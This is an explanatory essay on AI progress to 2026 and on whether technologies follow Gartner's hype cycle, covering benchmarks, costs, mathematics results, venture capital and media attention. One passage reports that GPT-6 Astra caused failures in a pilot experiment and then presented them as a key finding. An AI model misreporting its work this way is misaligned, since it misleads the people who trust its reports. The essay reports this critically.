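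By February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The plausible range was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Its tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

### The price of a given level of ability

To track prices fairly, researchers pick a test score and look up the cheapest model that reached it at each date. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* did this for the score of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a broad multiple-choice exam. The price of processing a million pieces of text at that level fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a 286-fold drop. The research group Epoch AI has since found that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology, as Stewart (2026)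 summarises in *The Epoch Brief*.

This applies to abilities that AI already has. The newest abilities still cost a lot. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic charges $8 per million pieces of text that Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. Long tasks also use far more text than a chat, so bills can rise while prices fall. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 a day in October.

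Speed has improved too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's September 2026 model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The improvement is incremental, but an office that runs hundreds of such tasks a day would notice it.

### Code written by AI

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. By September 2025, the first part of his prediction had proved wrong for the software industry as a whole. Even Google, which builds its own models, said in October 2025 that AI was writing nearly half of its code.

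The forecast came true at Anthropic itself, though exactly when is unclear. Amodei said in autumn 2025 that it already held for many of the company's teams. A securities filing later gave a firmer figure, with Claude writing over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Engineers were each contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

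The share of code that AI writes can overstate its share of the work. If an engineer spends a morning deciding what to build and Claude then writes it in ten minutes, the code is still "100% AI-written". Anthropic also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. This is much lower than 90%, but the figure was under 1% only six months earlier.

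In autumn 2025 OpenAI also set itself the goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. By "intern" the company means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote the definition and did the measuring, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Its next, harder goal is a system that could set its own research questions, which it hopes to have by March 2028 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

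### Mathematics

Forecasters who did well on other subjects greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but a Google model reached 50.3%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2035 among people with strong forecasting records and 2030 among AI specialists. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

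Models were solving research-level problems soon afterwards. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written by experts, on which the best model scored about 2%. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that the hardest problems would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". It also reports that OpenAI's next model, o3, solved 25% of the whole set just over a month later. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was scoring 97.6% on the hardest versions, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers.

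FrontierMath problems have known answers. In May 2026 an OpenAI model went further and disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question in geometry. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude.

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …. Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers. It equals zero at infinitely many points that control how the prime numbers spread out, and Riemann conjectured that all of these points have a real part of exactly ½. If he was right, a standard formula for counting primes is never far off. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the formula's error there would be at most about 1.1 million, or 0.003%.

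The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many considered the most famous open problem in mathematics, was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks. Alpöge guided the approach at first, so the work was joint at least in its early stages. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

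Automatic checking probably explains part of the forecasters' error. When a computer can mark the answers, a model can attempt millions of problems in training and learn from each result. A radiologist's year of work, or a taxi's handling of a strange roadworks layout, is harder to mark. The forecasts discussed here can't show how accurate AI forecasts are on average, though, because they are well known and people tend to remember spectacular misses.

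### The same models at ordinary work

Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind call models "jagged" because they perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail others that most people find simple (*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, 2026). Standard tests can hide this unevenness. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many such tests into a single scale (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

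Epoch also tested models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders marked the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

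Some of the mistakes were serious. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A junior researcher might make the same mistake, but it would have misled any reader who trusted the write-up. Hong and colleagues point out that a human employee who submitted any one of the outputs would have had to revise or redo it.

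The November follow-up, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and chose their own output over better human work.

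A model that meets 82% of requirements on average can still fail most tasks, because the chance of missing at least one requirement grows with their number, much as the chance of an error grows with an agent's steps. If a task had ten independent requirements, the model would meet them all only 14% of the time. On a test built from weeks of office emails, meeting transcripts and data files, Claude Fable 5 met the highest share of criteria but satisfied every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

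The second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), *The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimates how often agents complete the tasks OpenAI's researchers actually give them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

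OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise does not measure improvement in ability alone. Researchers might have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, which would inflate the later figures, or begun assigning harder tasks, which would lower them.

Paid freelance work shows a similar mix of low scores and fast gains. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported a top score of 2.5% in October 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) later reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Headlines could accurately say that AI fails at about five in six projects or that its success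 rate has grown about sixfold.

### Will the effects be gradual?

Arguments about whether AI will change the world gradually often conflate improvements in its abilities with its diffusion into everyday use, which can happen at a different speed. Radiology software could match specialists on some tasks years ago, but hospitals have changed slowly. Chatbots spread very quickly while they were still unreliable. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion across its products by September 2026. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has also more than doubled. But people can use a chatbot every day, for example to find recipes, without reorganising their workplaces.

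In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to improve rapidly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than ability will. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, repeats their example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the underlying view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They do not use "normal" to mean minor, since they count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

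In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel had previously thought that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was at least the better part of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. That speed may not carry over to other fields, because a computer can check a proof, whereas judging whether a research direction is worth a year's work takes much longer. AI research lies between the two, since a training run produces a score, but only after using a lot of expensive computing.

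The steps that agents don't speed up limit how much faster a whole project can go. If coding and monitoring take up 60% of a research project and agents do them ten times faster, the project takes 40% + 6% = 46% of the original time, so it runs about 2.2 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would only raise that to 2.5. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its own counts of code and experiments.

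The calculation assumes that the other 40% stays as slow as before, and the two sides disagree mainly about this assumption. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger theahura argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If it does, the remaining 40% shrinks as well. This is a good answer for research inside an AI company but a weaker one for medicine, where even a better researcher has to wait five years to learn whether patients survive that long, and regulators may insist on a human decision.

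So Patel could be right about 2030 even if hospitals, courts and schools take decades to adapt, as Kapoor and colleagues argue. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do also differ widely, and none of the forecast dates has arrived yet. In a debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.

Epoch's experiment is a small example of steady improvement leading to sudden use. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Models had been getting better at charts for years, but Epoch changed its routine only once the results needed little correction. A research group that studies AI can make such a change faster than a hospital, which has to satisfy its regulators, insurers and staff first.

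## Do technologies really follow a hype cycle?

People often expect a disappointing technology to recover once the excitement has passed. The best-known version of this idea is the hype cycle, a curve that the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn drew in 1995. It began as a single research note, but clients kept asking for updates. According to *Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2019), Gartner was publishing around 100 such charts a year by 2019, covering about 1,900 technologies. If most technologies follow the curve, blockchain's crash and companies' disappointment with AI projects are both stages on the way to ordinary usefulness.

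### The five phases

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe the phases as follows.

1. *Technology Trigger:* A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts attention. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist.
2. *Peak of Inflated Expectations:* The press speculates about the technology and start-ups multiply, but the first products are expensive or hard to use. In 2002 a Bluetooth headset cost $200, although the chip inside would probably end up costing about $5.
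3. *Trough of Disillusionment:* Some early trials fail publicly, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or close. The survivors keep improving their products.
4. *Slope of Enlightenment:* Companies learn where the technology helps and what it costs. At the start of this phase, often far fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted it.
5. *Plateau of Productivity:* Mainstream adoption takes off, typically once about 30% of the intended users have the technology.

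Linden and Fenn estimate that most technologies with few obstacles take five to eight years to go through the hype cycle. Some take only two to four years, and others a decade or two.

### Two curves added together

Fenn and a colleague, Mark Raskino, later explained the shape as two curves joined together. A bell curve shows enthusiasm rising and falling, while an S-curve shows the technology itself improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A simple equation with this shape is:

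*h*(*t*) = *A*·exp(−(*t* − *t*₁)²/2*s*²) + *L*/(1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*₂)))

*h* is the height of the curve in year *t*. Excitement peaks at height *A* in year *t*₁, and a larger *s* makes it last longer. Maturity rises towards a ceiling *L*, fastest in year *t*₂, and a larger *k* makes the rise steeper. With *A* = 1, *t*₁ = 2, *s* = 1, *L* = 0.8, *k* = 1 and *t*₂ = 7, the height is about 1.0 in year 2, 0.11 in year 5 and 0.76 in year 10, so the curve has a peak, a trough and a recovery.

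If *L* is zero, there is no recovery, but the peak hardly changes, falling from 1.005 to 1.000. In year 4, when most of the excitement has gone, the height is 0.14 instead of 0.17. News coverage varies by far more than that from month to month, so someone following it would probably be unable to tell the two technologies apart. By year 10, the technology that recovers is at 0.76 and the other is at zero. The equation can describe either outcome afterwards, but it can't be used to predict which will occur, because the size of the excitement has no bearing on *L*.

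Setting *A* to zero instead gives a technology that spreads without any boom. Linden and Fenn accept that all these things happen. They say text messaging skipped the peak and the trough, and they call interactive television a "ghost", a technology that basically worked but never interested enough users. AI is one of their "phoenix" technologies, which keep swinging between enthusiasm and disappointment. These observations are sensible, but a model with so many exceptions rules out very little.

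### What the charts measure

Neither axis of the hype cycle chart has a unit. The horizontal axis shows time, but one technology may cross the chart in two years and another in twenty. Linden and Fenn labelled the vertical axis "visibility", whereas later charts use "expectations", and the two can move in opposite directions. When the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, news coverage of cryptocurrency was heavy while expectations for it were falling. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, also criticise this ambiguity and doubt that a single measure can represent everyone with a stake in a technology.

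Gartner's analysts decide by discussion where to place each technology on the hype cycle chart. Linden and Fenn explain that the analysts place young technologies mainly by the amount of hype, and older ones mainly by maturity and adoption. The left and right sides of the chart therefore measure different things.

Analysts have also said in interviews that they never move a technology backwards, but two entries on the AI chart moved back in 2024. One analyst described a rule that removes entries after three years at most. Under such a rule, a technology that stays in the trough will disappear from the chart, where it would otherwise be a counterexample. Even without this rule, the charts would be poor evidence for the curve, because analysts have to place every technology somewhere on it.

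### Tests of the curve

Booms in attention are easy to find. Alkemade and Suurs, cited by Shi and Herniman, analysed several thousand expressions of expectation about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, and found signs of hype in all three technologies they followed. Shi and Herniman report that most academic work likewise confirms that hype exists, using patents, news coverage or searches, but does not explain why it rises and falls or how it leads to adoption.

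*Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, which differ both as technologies and in who would use them, and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". How well a field copes with disappointment depends partly on how expectations at different levels interact. For example, a failed trial might discredit one treatment but leave hopes for gene therapy as a whole intact. Three cases are too few to show how common any pattern is, but their differences are evidence against a standard one.

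Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009, which contained 46 technologies. For a small sample of three (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared the charts with counts of news articles and online searches. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model.

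In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology data and found inconsistencies. They suggested marking hype on ordinary adoption curves without assuming that a whole cycle will follow.

In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany went through Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies since 2000. Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then moved roughly as the curve predicts. Space on the charts is limited, so analysts may drop a technology that is doing well. But Mullany also found that the charts had missed most of the period's important technologies in their early stages, which is a more serious failing because the charts are meant to spot them.

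In August 2024, The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough of despondency, six in ten do not recover. Together, these figures imply that only about half of breakthrough technologies fall into the trough at all (20% ÷ 40%). Such estimates depend on what counts as excitement or recovery, but the true share completing the cycle would have to be two and a half times the estimate to reach even half.

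### Why enthusiasm can collapse suddenly

The tests do not explain why a boom often ends so abruptly. Hashemi and colleagues built a model in which delay alone is enough to cause an abrupt end. Potential buyers judge an innovation by the number of reports about it in a shared pool. Every report is enthusiastic when it enters. Experts check the reports one at a time, always taking the one that has waited longest. If it has waited less than a set time *T*, the innovation's flaws are not yet known, and the expert returns the report to the pool as a fresh enthusiastic one. If it has waited longer, the expert throws it out.

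Suppose that 10 new reports arrive each month, experts check 20 a month and *T* is six months. At first the experts reject nothing, because every report has waited only briefly, and the pool grows by 10 a month. Reports wait longer as the pool grows. In month 12 the pool holds 120 reports, so a report that enters then will wait six months (120 ÷ 20). The experts check it in month 18, when the pool has grown to 180. From then on they reject all 20 reports they check each month while only 10 arrive, and by month 30 the pool has shrunk to 60.

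The paper's formula for the height of the cycle is *T* multiplied by the checking rate, which here gives the drop of 120 reports. With these rates, the fall is already unavoidable in month 12, but the pool keeps growing for another six months. Hashemi and colleagues compare this to a Pythagorean cup, which fills normally until the liquid reaches the top of a hidden siphon and then drains itself.

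Both the height and the length of the cycle are proportional to *T*, so anything that exposes flaws sooner makes the hype smaller and shorter. This may be one reason booms differ so much between technologies. Anyone trying GPT-5 could find its invented American states within minutes, but IBM and Maersk took four years to find out that the shipping industry would not fully commit to TradeLens.

The model is derived from assumptions, and Hashemi and colleagues do not fit it to the history of any real technology. It also covers only opinion, the left-hand side of Gartner's curve. It does not represent how good the innovation is, so the collapse would be the same for a useful product and a useless one. If the model runs past month 30, the pool refills and returns to 180 a year later, although the technology has not changed. A revival of interest is therefore weak evidence that a technology has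 matured.

Other models produce the full curve in other ways. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a model in which the press amplifies expectations while wider adoption pays for further improvements, so interest recovers as the technology gets better. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argue in *Mirage of maturity* (2026) that social dynamics alone can generate the whole pattern. If such different causes can produce the same curve, finding it in data does not show whether the technology improved.

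### Blockchain and AI on Gartner's charts

Blockchain at first seemed to follow the curve closely. It entered Gartner's chart of emerging technologies in 2016, near the peak, and was past the peak a year later. In 2019 Gartner described it as sliding into the trough and thought it might not transform business before 2028. Non-fungible tokens then had their own boom and were near the peak on the 2021 chart.

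Whether blockchain has since recovered depends on what counts as blockchain. The large business platforms closed, but people hold more than $300 billion of stablecoins. Gartner (2025) lists "programmable money", meaning money with rules for its use written into software, among that year's top innovations. Because the chart has no rule for deciding which evidence counts, an optimist can cite stablecoins and programmable money as the slope of enlightenment, while a sceptic can cite TradeLens as evidence against it.

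Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, was on Gartner's charts before ChatGPT existed. Gartner placed it at the peak in August 2023 and just past it in 2024. Headlines in 2025 included Jikguard's *Gen AI disillusionment looms, according to Gartner's 2025 Hype Cycle report*. IT-Online quotes the Gartner analyst Haritha Khandabattu describing a "gradual pivot" from generative AI towards AI agents and the data they need. Gartner placed agents at the peak of its 2025 AI chart and again on a separate 2026 chart for agentic AI. Its *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17% of surveyed organisations had deployed AI agents and that more than 60% expected to within two years.

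These positions do not fit Gartner's original definitions. Linden and Fenn put the peak at a time when almost nobody has adopted the technology, and the start of the slope at well under 5% adoption. At 17% adoption, agents should already be some way up the slope. Linden and Fenn allow for rare cases in which use takes off before the hype peaks, and AI may be one. If it is, the chart's usual advice about timing does not apply to it.

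The "disillusionment" with generative AI in 2025 was mainly about what companies were getting from their own AI projects. ChatGPT kept gaining users that year, and models kept improving. The hype cycle chart shows each technology as a single dot, so it can't show use and ability rising while satisfaction falls.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, argue that AI is a changing collection of techniques, each with its own ups and downs. Software agents have been through the hype cycle more than once. In 1996 Hyacinth Nwana warned that companies which ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri", but three years later Nwana and a co-author wrote that expectations had been too high. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen add that this history proves nothing about today's agents, since neural networks also went through several cycles before their breakthrough in the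 2010s. The 2003 report showed that interest in AI kept returning but did not identify which revival would last.

### The curve as a rule of thumb

The best defence of the hype cycle is that buyers need a warning more than a scientific law. Linden and Fenn's main advice is not to adopt a technology just because it is fashionable, or ignore it just because it no longer is. They call the curve an educational tool and recommend other methods for ranking technologies. Gartner tells clients to consider their appetite for risk. It says adventurous firms can move early if they accept that some bets will fail, while more moderate ones should insist on a sound analysis of costs and benefits. The curve has also had successes, such as in 1999, when Fenn's colleague Alexander Drobik used it to predict the dotcom collapse.

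But Gartner analysts Linden and Fenn also call the pattern "inevitable", and Fenn and Raskino's book claims to offer managers a proven way to anticipate innovation, according to the 2009 review *A model for picking technology winners?*. Some large US banks have used the charts to set their innovation budgets, according to one analyst, and some suppliers change their plans to suit the charts. A technology's position on a chart can therefore help to bring about the predicted outcome, a little like the promise-requirement cycle, in which a funded promise becomes a target.

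The tests contradict the claim that recovery is inevitable, but not the warning about the peak. This matters most to a buyer considering a technology in the trough. Suppose a project costs $1 million and will return $2 million if the technology recovers, or nothing if it doesn't. If recovery were certain, the project would make $1 million. With The Economist's estimate of a 40% chance, it would lose $200,000 on average. To justify going ahead, a manager would need evidence other than the curve, such as a successful trial in the company's own warehouse.

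## Why do claims of disruption get more notice than gradual progress?

If a trial shows that new software cuts a warehouse's running costs by 3%, the manager has better evidence than any position on Gartner's chart provides, but hardly anyone outside the company will hear about the result. Trade magazines repeated Gartner's $3.1 trillion forecast for blockchain, though it was based on much less evidence.

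Claims of disruption get more notice than gradual progress partly because bold promises attract money. But they would probably get more notice even if nobody exaggerated, because small gains are hard for investors, reporters and statisticians to see.

### How a promise becomes a target

An engineer with an untested technology has no sales figures to show and must describe its future instead. Since the 1990s, researchers in the sociology of expectations have studied the effects of such descriptions. Dandurand, Claveau and colleagues (2020), in *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, summarise the field's central idea that expectations help shape the technology they describe because people act on them. Very negative expectations can end a line of research, and very hopeful ones can sustain a whole industry. Expectations can influence even people who don't share them. An aid worker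 who thinks machine learning is a waste of scarce money may still know that most colleagues expect a lot from it.

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. The process, now known as the promise-requirement cycle, runs roughly like this:

1. A company or researcher makes a broad promise, for example that a shared ledger will spare stockbrokers the work of checking their records against the exchange's.
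2. Backers, customers and regulators turn the promise into specific requirements, such as a launch date.
3. The project gets money, and time in which it does not have to earn any.
4. The backers compare its progress with the requirements.
5. The promoters strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise. The cycle then starts again with new money, or ends.

The Australian Securities Exchange missed several launch dates, setting a new one each time, until an outside review found how much of the software was unfinished.

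OpenAI promised an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it both defined the requirement and judged the result. A company that judges its own results can easily be too generous, but setting a public deadline is also a way to tell several thousand employees what to work on.

A project's results can fall far from what its promoters first promised. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, lists blockchain and autonomous vehicles among the technologies that have gone through such cycles of promise and delivery, and points out that a result only has to be convincing enough to secure another round of funding. Audétat also describes fields that keep their money and credibility without such results, while the breakthrough is always a few years off, and others that produce results but lose their funding because venture capitalists do not find them attractive.

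Promoters of new fields tend to make the boldest promises. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promoters have a greater need to talk of revolution when the technology is less certain and the group working on it is less settled, because they have little else to hold the group together. People in established fields rely on planning and administration instead. If this is right, a claim of disruption is mostly a sign of how new a field is and is weak evidence of its quality.

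Brown and Michael interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients, which had been the subject of great hopes in the early 1990s. Most of them remembered the disappointment but disagreed about whether it would be repeated with stem cells. A kidney specialist thought stem cells would face fewer obstacles, because putting a pig's kidney into a person was "an unnatural thing to do". A biotechnology researcher expected them to hit the same brick walls, and explained the optimism by the need for money: "the pressure is to hype". (Surgeons first transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient in 2024, so the original promise was not empty, only very early.)

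The researcher's doubts fit a pattern that Brown and Michael take from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. People who produce a piece of knowledge know its weak points, those who only use it tend to be the most certain of it, and supporters of a rival approach doubt it. The same person can be cautious in the laboratory and certain in front of investors, and the public is likely to hear only the certain version.

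Brown and Michael also note that promoters can profit from rising share values long before anyone knows whether the technology works, while investors, patients and public bodies bear most of the losses if it fails. Initial coin offerings were an extreme case, because buyers paid in full before the network existed.

### Promises without a deadline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, though definitions differ. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for long-term overpromising that offers to transform civilisation without saying when. The paper argues that because the promise has no date, hardly anyone can check it in the present, while attention and investment continue.

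The argument rests on nine uncertainties. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Each gives promoters latitude in what they claim. In September 2024, for example, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean late 2032 if he meant three thousand days or mid-2038 if he meant five thousand. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added to the confusion by agreeing to define AGI by profits of at least $100 billion, which tests OpenAI's finances more than its software.

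Vague promises seem to last longer. The Australian exchange had to name a launch date, so its failure was public. The World Economic Forum's 2017 announcement of a new internet era had no date, and nobody has had to withdraw it. People can also find a new purpose for a broad technology after a failure, whereas a treatment for one disease either works or doesn't.

But "deep hype" is a poor description of much that AI companies have promised. Some of the forecasts that Belsunces Gonçalves quotes have dates, such as the 50% chance of AGI by 2028 that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave in 2011. Others concern abilities that anyone can test along the way. Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible. Researchers already disagreed about this in 2025, and AI's results in mathematics since then have made the assumption harder to defend. The paper analyses statements by AI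 leaders and does not try to separate investment attracted by the vague promises from investment attracted by ChatGPT's user numbers. The investors who agreed in April 2025 to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI had reason to consider both.

### The arithmetic of venture capital

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, most of which will fail, and this gives them a reason to prefer extreme outcomes. Suppose a fund has $5 million to invest. One start-up is certain to double the money, returning $10 million. Another has a 5% chance of growing a hundredfold, which would return $500 million, and is otherwise worthless. On average the second returns $25 million, two and a half times as much as the first.

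Actual returns are about this lopsided. Levine (2020), in *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think*, cites data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures in which 65% of funding rounds failed to return the money invested and only 4% returned more than ten times as much. CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment managers, outlines a hypothetical but typical portfolio of a hundred investments of $1 million. Sixty return nothing, twenty-five return 1.8 times the stake and ten return five times. Together these ninety-five return only the $95 million they cost, so all of the fund's profit comes from the last five, of which four return 18 times the stake and one returns 50 times.

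OpenAI built the same logic into its structure. When it began taking outside investment in 2019, it capped its first investors' profits at 100 times their stake, a limit that almost no other business would have a reason to set.

The $5 million example leaves out a lot, though. The fund gets nothing 95% of the time, and if it makes 20 such investments, there is still a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all of them fail. Even this figure assumes that each start-up succeeds or fails independently, but companies that depend on the same technology tend to fail together, as token projects did in 2018.

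Waiting also costs money. A hundredfold rise might take ten years, during which the company would sell new shares to pay for its growth. If this halves the fund's share, a success brings in $250 million, which at a 5% chance of success averages $12.5 million. For a fund that wants to earn 15% a year, $12.5 million in ten years is worth only $3.1 million today. If the certain doubling takes three years, the $10 million it brings in is worth $6.6 million today, so the dull company becomes the better investment.

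Above all, nobody knows the chance is 5%. In the simple version, the long shot beats the certain doubling only if its chance is above 2%, and no investor can reliably tell 1% from 5% for a company without a product. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) describes the chances of success as low, extremely skewed and "unknowable until an investment is made". A founder with a compelling story therefore only has to shift the investor's guess by a few percentage points to make the long shot look like the better bet.

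Van Balen, Tarakci and Sood, in *Do Disruptive Visions Pay Off?*, compared how strongly Israeli start-ups described themselves as overturning existing markets with their first round of funding. An increase of one standard deviation in disruptive language was associated with 22% better odds of getting funded, but 24% less money for those that succeeded. *Disruptive Startups Get Funding More Easily, but Less of It* (2018), a summary of the same research, gives a sample of 918 companies and puts the typical reduction at $87,000 in a seed round, the earliest stage, and $361,000 in the larger round that usually follows.

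A 22% increase in the odds of getting funded raises the chance by less than 22%. If one start-up in five normally gets funded, for example, the chance rises from 20% to about 23%. The chance can rise by at most 22% while the amount raised falls by 24%, so a founder who uses more disruptive language should expect at least 7% less money on average from the first round (1.22 × 0.76 = 0.93). This is a rough calculation, since it multiplies two separate estimates and leaves out later rounds, which a start-up may never reach without first-round funding.

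Van Balen and colleagues explain the pattern by treating an early investment as an option, meaning a right to put in more money later. A small stake lets investors avoid missing the next giant while they wait for better information before investing more. Start-ups that talk about disruption may differ from others in ways the data do not capture, so the researchers also ran an online experiment that randomly varied the pitch. It gave the same two results and indicated that hopes of extraordinary returns were behind them. Their work is good evidence that claims of disruption get noticed, but getting noticed does not necessarily mean raising more money.

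Huge returns don't require a claim of disruption either. Kerr and colleagues recount that in 1999 the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each invested $12.5 million in Google, a start-up that claimed to have a better search engine. Sequoia's stake was worth more than $4 billion by 2005. Several search engines already existed, so Google offered an incremental improvement, but to a very large number of people and at almost no extra cost per search.

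Venture investors also prefer ideas that they can judge quickly. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* that as early tests became cheaper, investors put small sums into more start-ups and abandoned them more readily. The share of innovation in complex technologies, where early tests cost more and reveal less, fell. A chatbot can impress an investor in an afternoon and a newly issued token has a market price within days, but finding out whether a new settlement system for a stock exchange works takes years.

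Firms that make dependable small improvements can often do without venture capital. They can pay for the work out of earnings or borrow from a bank, which needs only to be repaid and gains nothing extra from a hundredfold success. But a bank loan for work such as improving freezer controllers is not usually announced in a press release, so the work gets less notice.

### What reaches the news

News is about events, and companies can create events by making announcements. In 2018 Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, at Oxford University's Reuters Institute, examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published over eight months of that year. Nearly 60% were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources in the articles came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

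These figures show who set the agenda, but they don't show that the articles were wrong, since a report on a product launch can be critical. They also predate ChatGPT. In 2018 most reporters had to take a company's word for what its AI could do, whereas anyone with a browser could later ask GPT-5 for a map of the United States and see the mistakes.

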